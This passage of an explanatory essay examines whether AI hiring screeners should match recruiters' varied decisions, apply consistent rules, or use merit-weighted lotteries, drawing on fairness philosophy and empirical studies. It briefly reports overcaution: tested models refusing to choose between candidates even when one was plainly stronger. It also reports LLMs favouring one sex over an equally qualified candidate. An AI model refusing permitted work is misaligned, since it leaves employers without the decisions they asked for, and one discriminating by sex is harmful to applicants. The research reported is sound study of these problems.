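Random weights beat the experts in 77% of runs at Company A and in every run on both of Company B's samples, as long as the computer applied the same weights to every candidate. Changing the weights from one candidate to the next roughly halved the correlation. All the random weights were positive, so a better rating always helped. A rule that consistently counted leadership against people would not have done so well. Accuracy was measured against supervisors' ratings, which are also human judgements.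 The comparison is still directly relevant to matching, because drawing from the human distribution has much the same effect as sending each application to a new recruiter with her own weights.

Yu and Kuncel suggest averaging several experts' ratings as one way to reduce the inconsistency. A human distribution is such an average, so a defender of consistency can use it as a score. Suppose 70% of recruiters would advance one application and 40% would advance another. If the model applies a fixed cutoff to these scores, the weaker application can never advance while the stronger one is rejected. If the model instead matches the human rates, deciding on each application independently, this happens 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

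### Disagreement between recruiters and inconsistency within one

Because each recruiter in the example answered only once, the 40% share could reflect firm disagreement, indecision or a mixture of the two.

| Recruiters | Two different recruiters agree | One recruiter agrees with herself on a second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 40 always advance, 60 never do | 52% | 100% |
| Half advance on 70% of occasions, half on 10% | 52% | 70% |
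| Each advances on 40% of occasions | 52% | 52% |

Only a second reading, after the recruiter has forgotten the first, can tell the three cases apart.

If 40 of 100 recruiters firmly support an interview, a model that matches their 40% rate preserves a view that some of them hold. If all 100 waver, the model is imitating hesitation or mood, because none of them believes the application deserves an interview 40% of the time. But stable disagreement isn't automatically valuable. *Noise* counts the difference between a consistently lenient recruiter and a consistently strict one at the same firm as noise.

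A 2024 study by Kickresume, which makes tools for job seekers, measured both kinds of variation. Six recruiters judged whether candidates suited particular jobs. On 100 pairs of a résumé and a job advert that all six saw, their agreement averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between any two recruiters ranged from 0.34 to 0.66. The company then showed recruiters some of the same material again without telling them. The recruiters reliably rejected unsuitable candidates a second time, but only 40% of suitable candidates got a "yes" both times.

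That suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement about good candidates comes from individual recruiters judging inconsistently, and not only from differences between recruiters. But the sample was only six people, and Kickresume doesn't explain how it decided which candidates were suitable. It also reports the two kinds of variation on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

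Lerner and Bergman's study is bigger, but it compares different recruiters rather than two readings by the same one. Two recruiters who saw the same résumé agreed 64% of the time on whether to interview the candidate. Recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates overall, so independent guesses at that rate would have agreed about 53% of the time. These figures alone don't show whether the recruiters had different standards or would have contradicted themselves a day later.

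Mukherjee and Sehgal (2025), in *Consistency and Coherence in Hiring Decisions*, found a less direct sign of instability. They asked 240 employees of an Indian carmaker to divide 100 points among four hiring criteria, gave them an unrelated task, and then had them choose between two candidates in each of two scenarios. One scenario set high grades against sport and music, and the other set expertise against certainty that the candidate would accept the offer. In both, 57% of employees chose the candidate who was weaker on the criterion they had given more points. Mukherjee and Sehgal conclude that people lack insight into their own decisions. They may well be right, but the test is rough, because someone can care more about grades and still prefer a cricket captain with average grades if she thinks his lead in sport and music is large enough.

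Some of the disagreement at the carmaker was clearly systematic. Senior staff preferred the expert by 55% to 45%, while junior staff preferred the certain acceptance by 62% to 38%. Any study that pools the two groups records a split that partly reflects rank.

### Human decisions as a standard of validity

Recruiters could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Lerner and Bergman could check this because the engineers in their study had taken mock technical interviews on interviewing.io, the company that Lerner runs. The recruiters' decisions matched the result of a candidate's first interview 55% of the time. Candidates they gave at most a 5% chance of passing passed 47% of the time, and those they gave at least a 95% chance passed 64% of the time. Two simple statistical models, trained on past interview results and a few facts about each candidate, predicted better. A mock interview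 isn't a job, and the company has an interest in showing that résumés mislead, but the recruiters' forecasts were so far off that these caveats can explain only part of the error. Hoover quotes an estimate from *Noise* that even in face-to-face interviews, the candidate who does better is the better candidate only 56% to 61% of the time.

Wagner and Abend warn against treating what people say as fact. They mention research showing that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, although most bananas that people buy are yellow. A model can learn human text well and still be wrong about the world. Similarly, a model can learn that 40% of recruiters would advance an application without learning anything reliable about how well the applicant would do the job. Matching human decisions is a sensible target for predicting what recruiters would do, but an employer who wants good staff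 needs evidence about performance.

Castleman and colleagues draw this conclusion for audits. They call human decisions a poor baseline because recruiters make invalid and biased choices too. Instead, they require that relevant qualifications affect a model's decision (criterion validity) and that irrelevant characteristics don't (discriminant validity). To test criterion validity, they generated pairs of résumés from 186 real job descriptions, giving one candidate everything the other had plus one, two or three further qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, GPT-5 chose the stronger one in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés.

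This standard doesn't depend on any recruiter's opinion, and a matched model would fail it wherever recruiters sometimes prefer the weaker candidate. But it only covers pairs in which one candidate is at least as good in every relevant respect. It doesn't settle whether to choose a specialist or a generalist, or how to rank a career changer with excellent references, and recruiters are likely to disagree about these applications. So the argument from validity is very strong in easy cases, where recruiters mostly agree, but weaker in the cases that made matching attractive.

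### One employer or all employers

The case for consistency applies most clearly inside a single organisation. *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman says that noise is a problem especially among people whom an organisation expects to be interchangeable. Judges fit this description because they apply one body of law on behalf of one state, but a recruiter at a hospital and a recruiter at a games studio don't, because they hire for different organisations.

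The example of firms that prefer local candidates showed that a sector can keep its 40:60 split without random draws if each employer follows its own policy. Each employer then treats like cases alike and can give its reasons. If 40 employers would interview an applicant and 60 would not, an applicant who tries three of them at random has a 79% chance of at least one interview. A defender of consistency can accept this, and probably should, because the arguments about reasons and correctable errors don't depend on every employer having the same rule. Sibony's assumption that there is a truth in hiring can also hold, if that truth concerns how well someone would do a particular job at a particular firm.

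But many firms may not have a rule of their own. Mukherjee and Sehgal also gave their two scenarios to 118 business students, expecting people who worked for the same company to agree more than people who didn't. They found no significant difference: the employees split 33:67 and 43:57, and the students 32:68 and 41:59. If working for one firm doesn't produce a common standard, a model that always gives the same answer won't reveal one. Unless someone at the firm decides what it is looking for, the model will consistently apply whatever standard its developer trained into it.

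### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Much of the conflict between matching and consistency arises because the software allows only "advance" or "reject". If the model can also refer applications to a person, it can treat the clear ones consistently without having to decide the uncertain ones. Castleman and colleagues favour this in high-stakes decisions because, they argue, an unnecessary referral does less harm than an unjustified rejection.

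Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a version of it for a widely used hiring platform. Ordinary screening software gives each candidate one score and ranks them by it. Nair and colleagues instead repeatedly hide random parts of each candidate's profile and rescore it, which produces a range of scores for each person. They then draw one score per candidate from these ranges and rank everybody, repeating this many times. The result is a rank set, which gives the probability that a candidate comes first, second, third and so on. Rank entropy is zero for a candidate who comes tenth in every draw and high for one who might come anywhere between fifth and two-hundredth. The software puts candidates with high rank entropy in a separate table for the recruiter to review.

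They tried this on real job listings with pools of 1,000 candidates, of whom a recruiter would see 50. Most candidates' ranks overlapped so much that the software couldn't meaningfully separate them. The list also changed when candidates were sorted by average rank instead of the single score. In 15 of the 16 listings, fewer than a third of the candidates on either list were on both, and in one listing the two lists had nobody in common. An employer that always takes the top 50 scores is therefore consistent, but it may have little reason to prefer those 50 candidates to others.

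Rank entropy measures how much a score depends on particular details in the profile. It doesn't measure how much recruiters would disagree or how likely the candidate is to succeed. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true outcome of a screening decision. A participant in their focus group worried that recruiters would blame the candidate for the model's uncertainty.

Volume is the larger obstacle. According to Castleman and colleagues, some firms screen hundreds of thousands of résumés for one posting, and many applicants probably sit close to the line. If an employer receives 100,000 applications and refers a tenth, its staff must read 10,000, which takes more than 800 hours at five minutes each. At 31 seconds each, the median in Lerner and Bergman's study, it takes 86 hours, but the readings in that study were right 55% of the time. Models also add to the workload by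 refusing to choose when one candidate is plainly stronger. Such refusals made up over 90% of the errors on unequal pairs for most of the models that Castleman and colleagues tested.

A referral can also bring matching back unnoticed. If the borderline application goes to one randomly assigned recruiter who reads the same file, its chance of advancing is 40%, the same as if the model had drawn from the human distribution. A majority vote of three recruiters lowers the chance to 35%, and a vote of five lowers it to 32%, at three and five times the cost. To do better than a draw, the reviewer has to learn something that wasn't in the file, for example by phoning the applicant, but few employers will phone 10,000 applicants.

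## The case for a lottery weighted by merit or need

When an employer has more good applicants than interview places and can't afford to find out more about them, some good applicants will miss out whatever it does. Besides matching human decisions or always giving the best answer, it could hold a lottery in which applicants with greater merit or need have better odds. The number of recruiters who would have picked each person would not affect the odds.

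### Claims and fairness

The theory behind this view comes from the philosopher John Broome, who asked in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) when, if ever, fairness requires us to choose between candidates at random. His answer depends on what he calls claims. A person has a claim to a good if someone owes it to her in particular; a reason to give it to her is not enough. Needs can create claims, but they don't always. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. She may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped in the past, but not on most other people.

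In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson apply this to hiring, among other things. Even the best candidate has no claim to a job at a company with no openings, but once there is an opening, her merit may give her a stronger claim to it than her rivals have.

Claims differ from both benefits and rights. Suppose a hospital gives its only donor kidney to the patient who would gain most from it. On Broome's account, the patient who went without still had a claim to the kidney, and the hospital treated her unfairly if it simply overrode that claim. If only benefits mattered, she would have no grounds for complaint. But she had no right to the kidney, because a right would have settled who got it without any comparison between patients.

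Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to $1,000 should get $500 each. An interview can't be split, so an employer with one interview slot and two equal claimants can be perfectly fair only by interviewing neither. Piller explains that a lottery is therefore only second best for Broome, since it gives the claimants equal chances but still leaves one with the interview and the other with nothing. The employer should still hold the lottery if filling the slot matters more than the remaining unfairness.

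Writers disagree about what a lottery gives the people who lose it. Jain, Creel and Wilson describe a chance as the next best thing to receiving the good. Piller thinks such readings misunderstand Broome, because a lottery partly satisfies the demands of fairness without partly satisfying anyone's claim. If he is right, the case for lotteries doesn't depend on whether having had a chance is worth anything to an applicant who loses.

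Jain, Creel and Wilson draw two conditions from the theory. People with stronger claims should have a better chance, but stronger claims shouldn't completely override weaker ones, so everyone with a claim should have some chance. An employer that always takes the top-ranked applicants breaks both conditions, because the rest have no chance regardless of how strong their claims are. A lottery with equal odds gives everyone a chance but ignores the strength of their claims.

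### Three applicants and one place

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are competing for one interview, and their claims have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the basic lottery that Jain, Creel and Wilson propose, each person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the sum of all three strengths, which is 1.5. Suppose also that 70% of recruiters would pick Ana, 20% Ben and 10% Chloe.

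| Applicant | Strength of claim | Weighted lottery | Matching | Strongest claim always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 27% | 10% | 0% |

If the employer had two interviews to give, it would draw one candidate, recalculate the odds for the other two and draw again. The three candidates' overall chances of an interview would be about 75%, 68% and 58%.

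Matching gives Ana much better odds than the lottery does because each recruiter names only a favourite, so a small lead in merit can win most of the votes. If every recruiter agreed that the claims were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, they would all pick Ana, and a matched model would never interview Ben or Chloe. Matching can also put the candidates' odds in the wrong order. If most recruiters dislike Ana's accent, her odds may be the worst of the three even though her claim is the strongest.

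However, the two approaches become more similar if the recruiters judge each application separately. Perhaps 60% would advance Ana, 50% Ben and 40% Chloe. An employer that measured merit by recruiters' approval could use these shares as the claims, and the lottery would then depend on human decisions. This could easily happen by accident. Jain, Creel and Wilson's example of what an employer wants from an interview is whether the candidate would be hired. A model would have to learn that from past human decisions, not from how well people did the job.

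The lottery also requires comparing applicants. A matched model can decide on one application without knowing who else applied, but Ana's 40% chance depends on how she compares with Ben and Chloe. A language model that reads one file and returns "advance" or "reject" can't run this lottery by itself, but it could score each file, and other software could then hold the draw.

### Measuring the strength of a claim

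Some critics of Broome say that nobody can calculate the right odds, because it is unclear how much more an arm should count than a finger. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, replies that a lottery requires only the relative strengths of the claims. If Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, her chance should be 2/3 and his should be 1/3. Sharadin also argues that a theory of fairness can cover what to do with claims of a given strength without covering how to measure them.

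This may rescue Broome's theory, but it doesn't help an employer set the odds. A screening score may show that Ana ranks above Chloe without showing how many times stronger her claim is. If the software vendor added 1 to every score, the claims would become 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. The ranking would stay the same, but Ana's chance would fall from 40% to 36% and Chloe's would rise from 27% to 31%. A probability, such as the chance that an applicant would do the job well, avoids this problem because it has a natural zero. The employer would still have to decide that merit consists of this probability.

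### Very unequal claims

The philosopher Brad Hooker, whom Piller quotes, objects to weighted lotteries with an example in which you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger. If a life is about a thousand times more important than a finger, a weighted lottery would give me the medicine about once in a thousand draws. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk, and thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

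Piller suspects that the example is persuasive partly because saving a life does far more good than saving a finger. He prefers a case in which both people would benefit equally. Two colleagues finish a job early and one of them can go home. If one did nine times as much of the work, it would be seriously unfair for the other to win a 90:10 lottery and leave. Piller therefore agrees with Hooker about very unequal claims, but he doesn't think Broome has to disagree.

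Piller compares two kinds of unfairness. Giving the good directly to the stronger claimant takes away the other person's chance, while holding a lottery risks satisfying the weaker claim. If the claims are 51:49, giving the good directly takes a 49% chance from someone whose claim is almost as strong, while a lottery can at worst satisfy a slightly weaker claim. If they are 90:10, the weaker claimant loses only a 10% chance, and it would be much worse if she won a lottery. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when the claims are similar, and points out that Broome himself recommends lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

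Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives lotteries a smaller role. He argues that fairness in the outcome always takes priority over any fairness a lottery adds. An employer that accepted this would use a lottery only to break ties. Broome had already given a reason to resist that conclusion, as Piller reports. If lotteries were fair only between exactly equal claims, the slightest difference in strength would outweigh the fairness a lottery adds, and Broome thinks that fairness is too important for that.

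Jain, Creel and Wilson respond to Hooker with a partial lottery, which only people near the cut-off enter. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and 250 interviews. In one of their versions, the employer would interview the 125 strongest applicants, enter the next 250 in a weighted lottery for the other 125 interviews, and reject the bottom 625. The 250th and 251st applicants would each have about an even chance of an interview, whereas a strict cut-off would give one only to the 250th. An outstanding applicant could not lose to a hopeless one.

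The partial lottery still has sharp cut-offs. The 376th applicant has no chance of an interview, while the 375th, whose claim is barely stronger, has a chance of a little under one half. The 125th is certain of an interview, but the 126th isn't. Broome's complaint about small differences still applies to these people, although each has less at stake than someone below a single cut-off.

### What the lottery costs

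To work out what an employer gives up by randomising, Jain, Creel and Wilson measure the "utility" of a selection by its precision, the share of selected people who turn out the way the decision-maker wanted. For interviews, this could be the share of interviewed candidates who would be hired. Expected utility is the average probability of success among the people selected. This measure leaves out how the applicants fare and whether the process was fair, and an exceptional hire counts the same as an adequate one. Jain, Creel and Wilson take the decision-maker's point of view because it is the least favourable to randomising.

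In a simulation of 1,000 people with normally distributed claims, each employer selected a quarter of them after estimating every claim with a small error. The partial lottery in the interview example lowered expected utility by about 2%. With more than two employers, it also reduced systemic rejection, the share of people whom every employer turns down, by over 20%.

A partial lottery loses little because people near the cut-off have similar claims. In the simulation, claims are centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The strongest quarter have an average claim of about 0.69, compared with about 0.68 for the people a partial lottery selects. A weighted lottery over everyone would lower the average to about 0.54, barely better than an unweighted lottery. An employer in this setting would therefore lose a lot by using the full lottery, which follows Broome's conditions most closely.

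As with Creel and Hellman's remedy, each employer has to run its own lottery. How far systemic rejection falls also depends on how closely employers' decisions already agree. That level of agreement is an assumption in a simulation, and only field evidence can establish it.

Lotteries may also help when one success leads to another. An applicant who gets a good first job has a stronger claim to the next one, so employers who always choose the applicant with the strongest claim can keep rewarding the same people for an early advantage. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that lotteries leave fewer people with nothing but rejections if many people start with similar claims and an early success brings a large enough benefit.

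### When equally accurate models disagree

In practice, a model has to estimate people's claims, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, as Creel and Hellman's two classifiers did about Alice and Juan. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it often affects a large share of cases. Meyer and colleagues, in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Equally good linear models disagreed on 44% of cases, and equally good decision trees disagreed on 69%.

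*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near the cut-off and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Its effect once a system is in use is less clear. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there has been little evidence on whether arbitrary differences between models lead to arbitrary decisions.

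Jain, Creel and Wilson use disagreement among models to set the lottery odds. They train 11 models, each on a random half of the training data, and check whom each would select. Anyone whom all 11 select gets a place. Applicants whom only some models select enter a lottery for the remaining places, weighted by the share of models that selected them. For example, if three applicants are left for one place and 9, 6 and 3 models select them, their chances are 50%, 33% and 17%.

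This resembles matching, with models in place of recruiters. But while recruiters may disagree because of their preferences, moods or prejudices, these models disagree because they learned from different halves of the same data. Their disagreement shows how much a prediction depends on which past cases a model was trained on. That is a reason to doubt the prediction, and it makes sense for the odds to reflect it.

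They tested the method on Swiss data from 2003 about unemployed people. The task was to allocate scarce help, such as training, to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, so claims were based on need, not merit. Utility was the share of selected people who actually stayed unemployed that long. The table gives the results when a quarter of people could get help. Both lotteries in each row randomised the same share of places over the same share of people.

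| Type of model | Places in the lottery | People in the lottery | Utility with no lottery | Lottery by share of models | Lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the lottery covered about a third of the places and reduced utility by only 0.2 percentage points. People in the lottery had about a 54% chance of getting a place, on average. The loss was small partly because the predictions weren't very good. In the data, 44% of people who received no help were still unemployed after a year, so choosing at random would have scored about 44%, and the best model reached only 64%. Randomising among people near the cut-off would reduce utility more if the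 model could tell them apart.

It is not entirely clear which lottery produced these figures. The main text of *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* sets the weights by the share of models, but the pseudocode in its appendix uses the estimated claims.

Jain, Creel and Wilson also tried a lottery for outliers, people who are unlike most of those in the training data. When they used random forests, about 20% of people entered this lottery, but it offered only 1% of the places. Each person's chance was therefore little more than 1%, which seems a poor way to respect a claim that the model can't assess.

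Using the share of models has a more serious weakness, because a strong applicant may not be selected by any of them. An employer with 25 qualified applicants for ten jobs can choose ten of them in over 3.2 million ways. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that equally good models produce only a narrow range of such choices. They simulated a hospital selecting patients for a care programme, and used several methods to produce large sets of models with nearly the same accuracy. Two selections made with these models gave a patient the same outcome about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn from all the equally good ones.

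Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models. A lottery weighted by the share of models that would give each patient a place would therefore give these patients no chance. Jain, Wang and colleagues blame this partly on biases in the data, which can make every good model score some qualified people as risky. They recommend collecting more information about such people, since adding more models of the same kind won't help them.

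### Human inconsistency and the limits of lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson accept that human inconsistency should make outcomes less uniform than a single algorithm would. But they reject it as a substitute for a lottery, because nothing ensures that it distributes chances according to people's claims. Social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups. An employer can also adjust a lottery to suit the number of places and the uncertainty in its data, but it can't adjust its recruiters' inconsistency in this way. The same objection applies to a model that matches the variation in recruiters' decisions, because it copies their biases along with their inconsistency.

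Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal justice from their argument for lotteries, because a court has to find out whether the accusations against a defendant are true and respect her procedural rights. Her case doesn't compete with anyone else's, so it would be unfair to decide it by chance.

Some hiring decisions don't call for a lottery. Whether a nurse holds the required licence is a question of fact that doesn't depend on the other applicants. If an employer has promised to interview everyone who meets its criteria, an applicant who meets them is entitled to an interview and shouldn't have to win a draw. The argument for a lottery applies only when more people have good claims than there are places. So before deciding on a borderline application, an employer has to know whether advancing it would use up a place that someone else could have had.

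### What the public thinks of random outcomes

Some institutions already use lotteries to allocate scarce goods, such as places at public schools and medical schools, and treatments for COVID-19 (Jain, Creel and Wilson). But in the survey by Meyer and colleagues, respondents opposed randomising when equally good models disagree. The 358 participants, all crowdworkers in the United States, each considered one of eight tasks and made eight choices between pairs of solutions. They chose a random outcome in 27.9% of the pairs that included it, and a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one. Only automatically giving the person the undesirable outcome was about as unpopular as randomising.

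Respondents usually preferred keeping the original model to choosing at random. Meyer and colleagues find this puzzling, since someone who faces the system once can't predict the result either way. They suggest that people may value a predictable system that they can hold to account, or may assume that machine learning must be able to find the best allocation.

The survey is weaker evidence about weighted lotteries. Its random option was to choose the outcome randomly, with no mention of better odds for people with stronger claims. None of the tasks was about hiring, and the closest was putting employees on probation. Respondents also objected less to chance in decisions about rewards than in decisions about punishments. They could suggest their own solutions before seeing the list, and many of those who considered airline seat upgrades proposed choosing passengers at random.

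## How matching differs from fairness in each decision

Recruiters sometimes favor one applicant over another because of their names, so a model can match the distribution of human decisions perfectly and still discriminate. If the model never discriminates, its decisions may not match anyone's.

### Three tests that compare different things

Matching compares a model's repeated answers to one application with recruiters' answers to it. Per-answer fairness compares the answers to two applications that differ only in the applicant's group, such as the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. The decision should rest on relevant grounds and stay the same if the name changes. Group fairness compares selection rates over many applicants, usually with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

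Random draws make per-answer fairness harder to define, because two answers can differ by chance even if the name had no effect. One solution is to change the name but keep the same draw. Suppose the software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and advances the applicant if the number is below her chance of advancing. If her chance is 0.50 under one name and 0.35 under another, a number below 0.35 advances her under both names, and a number above 0.50 rejects her under both. A number between 0.35 and 0.50 advances her only under the first name. This happens in 15% of draws, which equals the total variation distance of 0.15 between the model's answers under the two names. A model that randomises is fair in this sense only if the chance is the same under both names.

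The table shows four models that each screen one CV under names A and B.

| Recruiters advance (A, B) | Model advances (A, B) | Matching | Per-answer fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% | Pass | Pass |
| 50%, 35% | 50%, 35% | Pass | Fail |
| 40%, 40% | 0%, 0% | Fail | Pass |
| 40%, 40% | 100%, 0% | Fail | Fail |

The model that always rejects meets per-answer fairness only if the rejection has a relevant reason, such as too little experience. For the model that advances 40% under each name, per-answer fairness depends on whether deciding at random is acceptable, and a rejected applicant may well argue that it isn't.

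A model can also be fair by group measures but unfair in individual answers, or the reverse. A model that prefers women for nursing jobs and men for building jobs could select women and men at the same overall rate, although the applicant's sex affects its decisions in both occupations. Conversely, a model might reject everyone without a required licence. If 80% of one group and 40% of another hold the licence, the impact ratio is 0.50 even though no decision depended on group membership.

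*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes how equal rates can hide deliberately unfair treatment. An employer required to interview enough minority candidates could purposely invite weak ones, then cite their poor performance to justify discrimination. The interview rates would look fair, but strong minority candidates would have been passed over.

### A gap that matching copies

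Suppose recruiters advance 50% of applications under name A and 35% of otherwise identical ones under name B. The impact ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. In the United States, federal agencies have treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a warning sign. A model that perfectly matches the recruiters' rates for each application has the same ratio, because the name is part of the application.

The employer could instead give both versions a 42.5% chance. That removes the gap, but the model's decisions then differ from the recruiters' by 0.075 in total variation under each name. The table compares this with other targets.

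| Target | Name A | Name B | Impact ratio | Distance from recruiters (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the recruiters | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 0, 0 |
| Just reach four-fifths | 47.2% | 37.8% | 0.80 | 0.028, 0.028 |
| Use the average for both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 1.00 | 0.075, 0.075 |
| Use the higher rate for both | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0, 0.150 |

Just reaching four-fifths doesn't make the decisions fair one by one, because the name still decides the outcome in about 9% of draws.

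The distances also don't show which common rate is best. For any rate between 35% and 50%, the two distances add up to 0.15. The average is equally far from both rates, but if 80% of applicants have name A, using it would lower the overall advance rate from 47% to 42.5%. Raising everyone to 50% makes sense if recruiters judge the CV on its merits under name A and penalise name B. But they may be giving name A an undeserved bonus, and comparing the two names can't distinguish a bonus from a penalty.

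By the strict definition, a model with a corrected target no longer has distributional pluralism, since recruiters don't advance 42.5% of applications under either name. But the correction keeps much of what made matching attractive. The target is still pluralist about the CV, because recruiters who want a specialist and recruiters who want a generalist both influence the applicant's chance. The employer has removed the influence of the name, which few defenders of pluralism would want to preserve. The evaluation also has to include the fairness constraint on the name, because total variation alone would rank this model below the one that copies the discrimination.

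The employer can also correct the target by removing the name from the CV, showing it to recruiters again and matching the share who would advance it. That share still comes from real human decisions, though on a slightly different question, and candidates whose CVs differ only in the name get the same chance.

Other details may still reveal the applicant's group, though. When Rozado removed the gender field from candidates' profiles but left their names, the share of models' favourable decisions that went to women fell only from 56.4% to 54.1%. Hiding group membership can also make decisions worse. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures, one that steers its most talented students into engineering and another that steers them into finance. An employer that ignores applicants' culture and picks finance graduates from both will miss the first culture's most talented students.

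Comparing names also partly solves the earlier problem of finding biased decisions without knowing each recruiter's reasons. If each recruiter would decide the same way on a second reading, at least 15 of the 100 would advance this CV under name A but reject it under name B. The employer can set a common rate without knowing which recruiters these are.

### Equal chances and different results

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, and they apply it to people's chances. Their classifier, M, gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). A separate measure, d(x, y), states how different two people are for the task in question, from 0 for no relevant difference up to 1. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

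D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between distributions, such as total variation. When the only options are "advance" and "reject", two people's chances of advancing can differ by at most d. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 40% chance, the other's must be between 30% and 50%. The same CV under two names should count as 0 apart, so a 50% chance under one and 35% under the other is unfair. But two equal applicants with a 40% chance each can get different results without any unfairness in this sense.

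This definition is hard to reconcile with the view that a model should always give its best answer. If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 70, an applicant with 70 is certain to advance and one with 69 is certain not to, although their files are almost equally good. Unless the applicants fall into clearly separate groups, an employer that wants to advance some and reject others can meet the definition only by making the chance of advancing rise gradually with the score, which means randomising near the cut-off.

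The share of people who make a given choice can rise gradually without anyone having planned it. Suppose 100 recruiters each use a fixed cut-off score, spread evenly from 60 to 80. Within that range, each extra point raises the share of recruiters who would advance an applicant by about five percentage points. A model that matched these shares would treat similar applicants similarly, even though no single recruiter does so near her own cut-off. This is a good argument for matching, but it works only where recruiters' quirks differ. If every recruiter mentally adds five points for name A, the matched model is 25 percentage points more likely to advance a mid-range applicant with that name than one with the same score and a different name.

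Individual fairness isn't sufficient for good decisions. An employer that gave every applicant the same 10% chance would satisfy it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the individually fair classifier that best serves the decision-maker's aims, and they show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it.

Choosing d is the harder problem. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this measure one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. Ideally it would capture who is truly similar to whom, but in practice it will probably be society's best approximation. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Recruiters who disagree about an applicant are likely to disagree about whom she resembles, too. Checking the condition is also laborious because it means comparing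 applicants pair by pair. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates this on a small sample of job applicants, but a pool of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs.

Treating similar people equally leads to equal selection rates only if the groups are similar. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap an individually fair rule can produce between two groups is their earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance members of one group would have to move for the groups to look the same. If everyone in one group is 0.15 behind a counterpart in the other, a fair rule can select 50% of one group and 35% of the other. The impact ratio is 0.70, the same as with the recruiters' preference for name A, but here the gap comes from relevant differences, as measured by d.

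Those differences may result from unequal opportunities, for which Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action". Their method links each member of the disadvantaged group to counterparts in the other group, keeping the average distance between them as small as possible, and gives her the average of those counterparts' chances. Selection rates become approximately equal. Similar people within each group still get similar chances, but similar people in different groups may not, because the method deliberately treats some people as closer than they are under d.

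### The applicant who loses the draw

This may not comfort an applicant who loses. She and a rival had equally good files and the same 40% chance of an interview, but only the rival got one. She can reasonably object that a chance of an interview is not what she applied for.

If there was only one interview place, the employer can reply that one of the two candidates had to miss out, as in any lottery between equal claims. A fixed rule would have had to choose between them by something irrelevant, such as whose file came first. But this reply fails if the employer could have interviewed both, and a matched model decides at random even then.

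She may also doubt that the draw was honest, because a rejection doesn't show what chance she had. To answer her, the employer would have to fix the method of drawing before seeing her application, then record her chance and the random number. She could then check that she lost a draw on the same terms as her rival. If her name had lowered her chance, the employer couldn't defend the rejection by saying the draw was fair.

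### Tests with equally qualified candidates

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them identical CVs under different names, and researchers now do much the same with language models. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, six fairly small open models had to choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", whom the prompt described as equally qualified.

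Ministral chose the woman in 1.4% of cases, Qwen in 17.3%, Llama 3.1 in 41.0%, Granite in 61.3%, Llama 3 in 73.2% and Gemma in 87.3%. According to the paper's abstract, most of the models tend to favour men, but on these figures three of the six favour women. Some of the rates partly reflect word order, since reversing the two names moved Ministral's rate from 1.4% to 99.9%.

The two candidates differed only in sex, so there was no relevant reason to prefer either. Choosing women half the time overall wouldn't have been enough to make the choices fair. Even when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's decision threshold so that it chose women for half of all jobs, the models still sorted men and women into different occupations. Depending on the model, between 21% and 38% of the women would have had to switch occupations for women and men to be distributed in the same way. Most models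 also tended to choose women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap was largest for Ministral, at 84 log points, which means that the jobs for which it chose women paid about 57% less than those for which it chose men.

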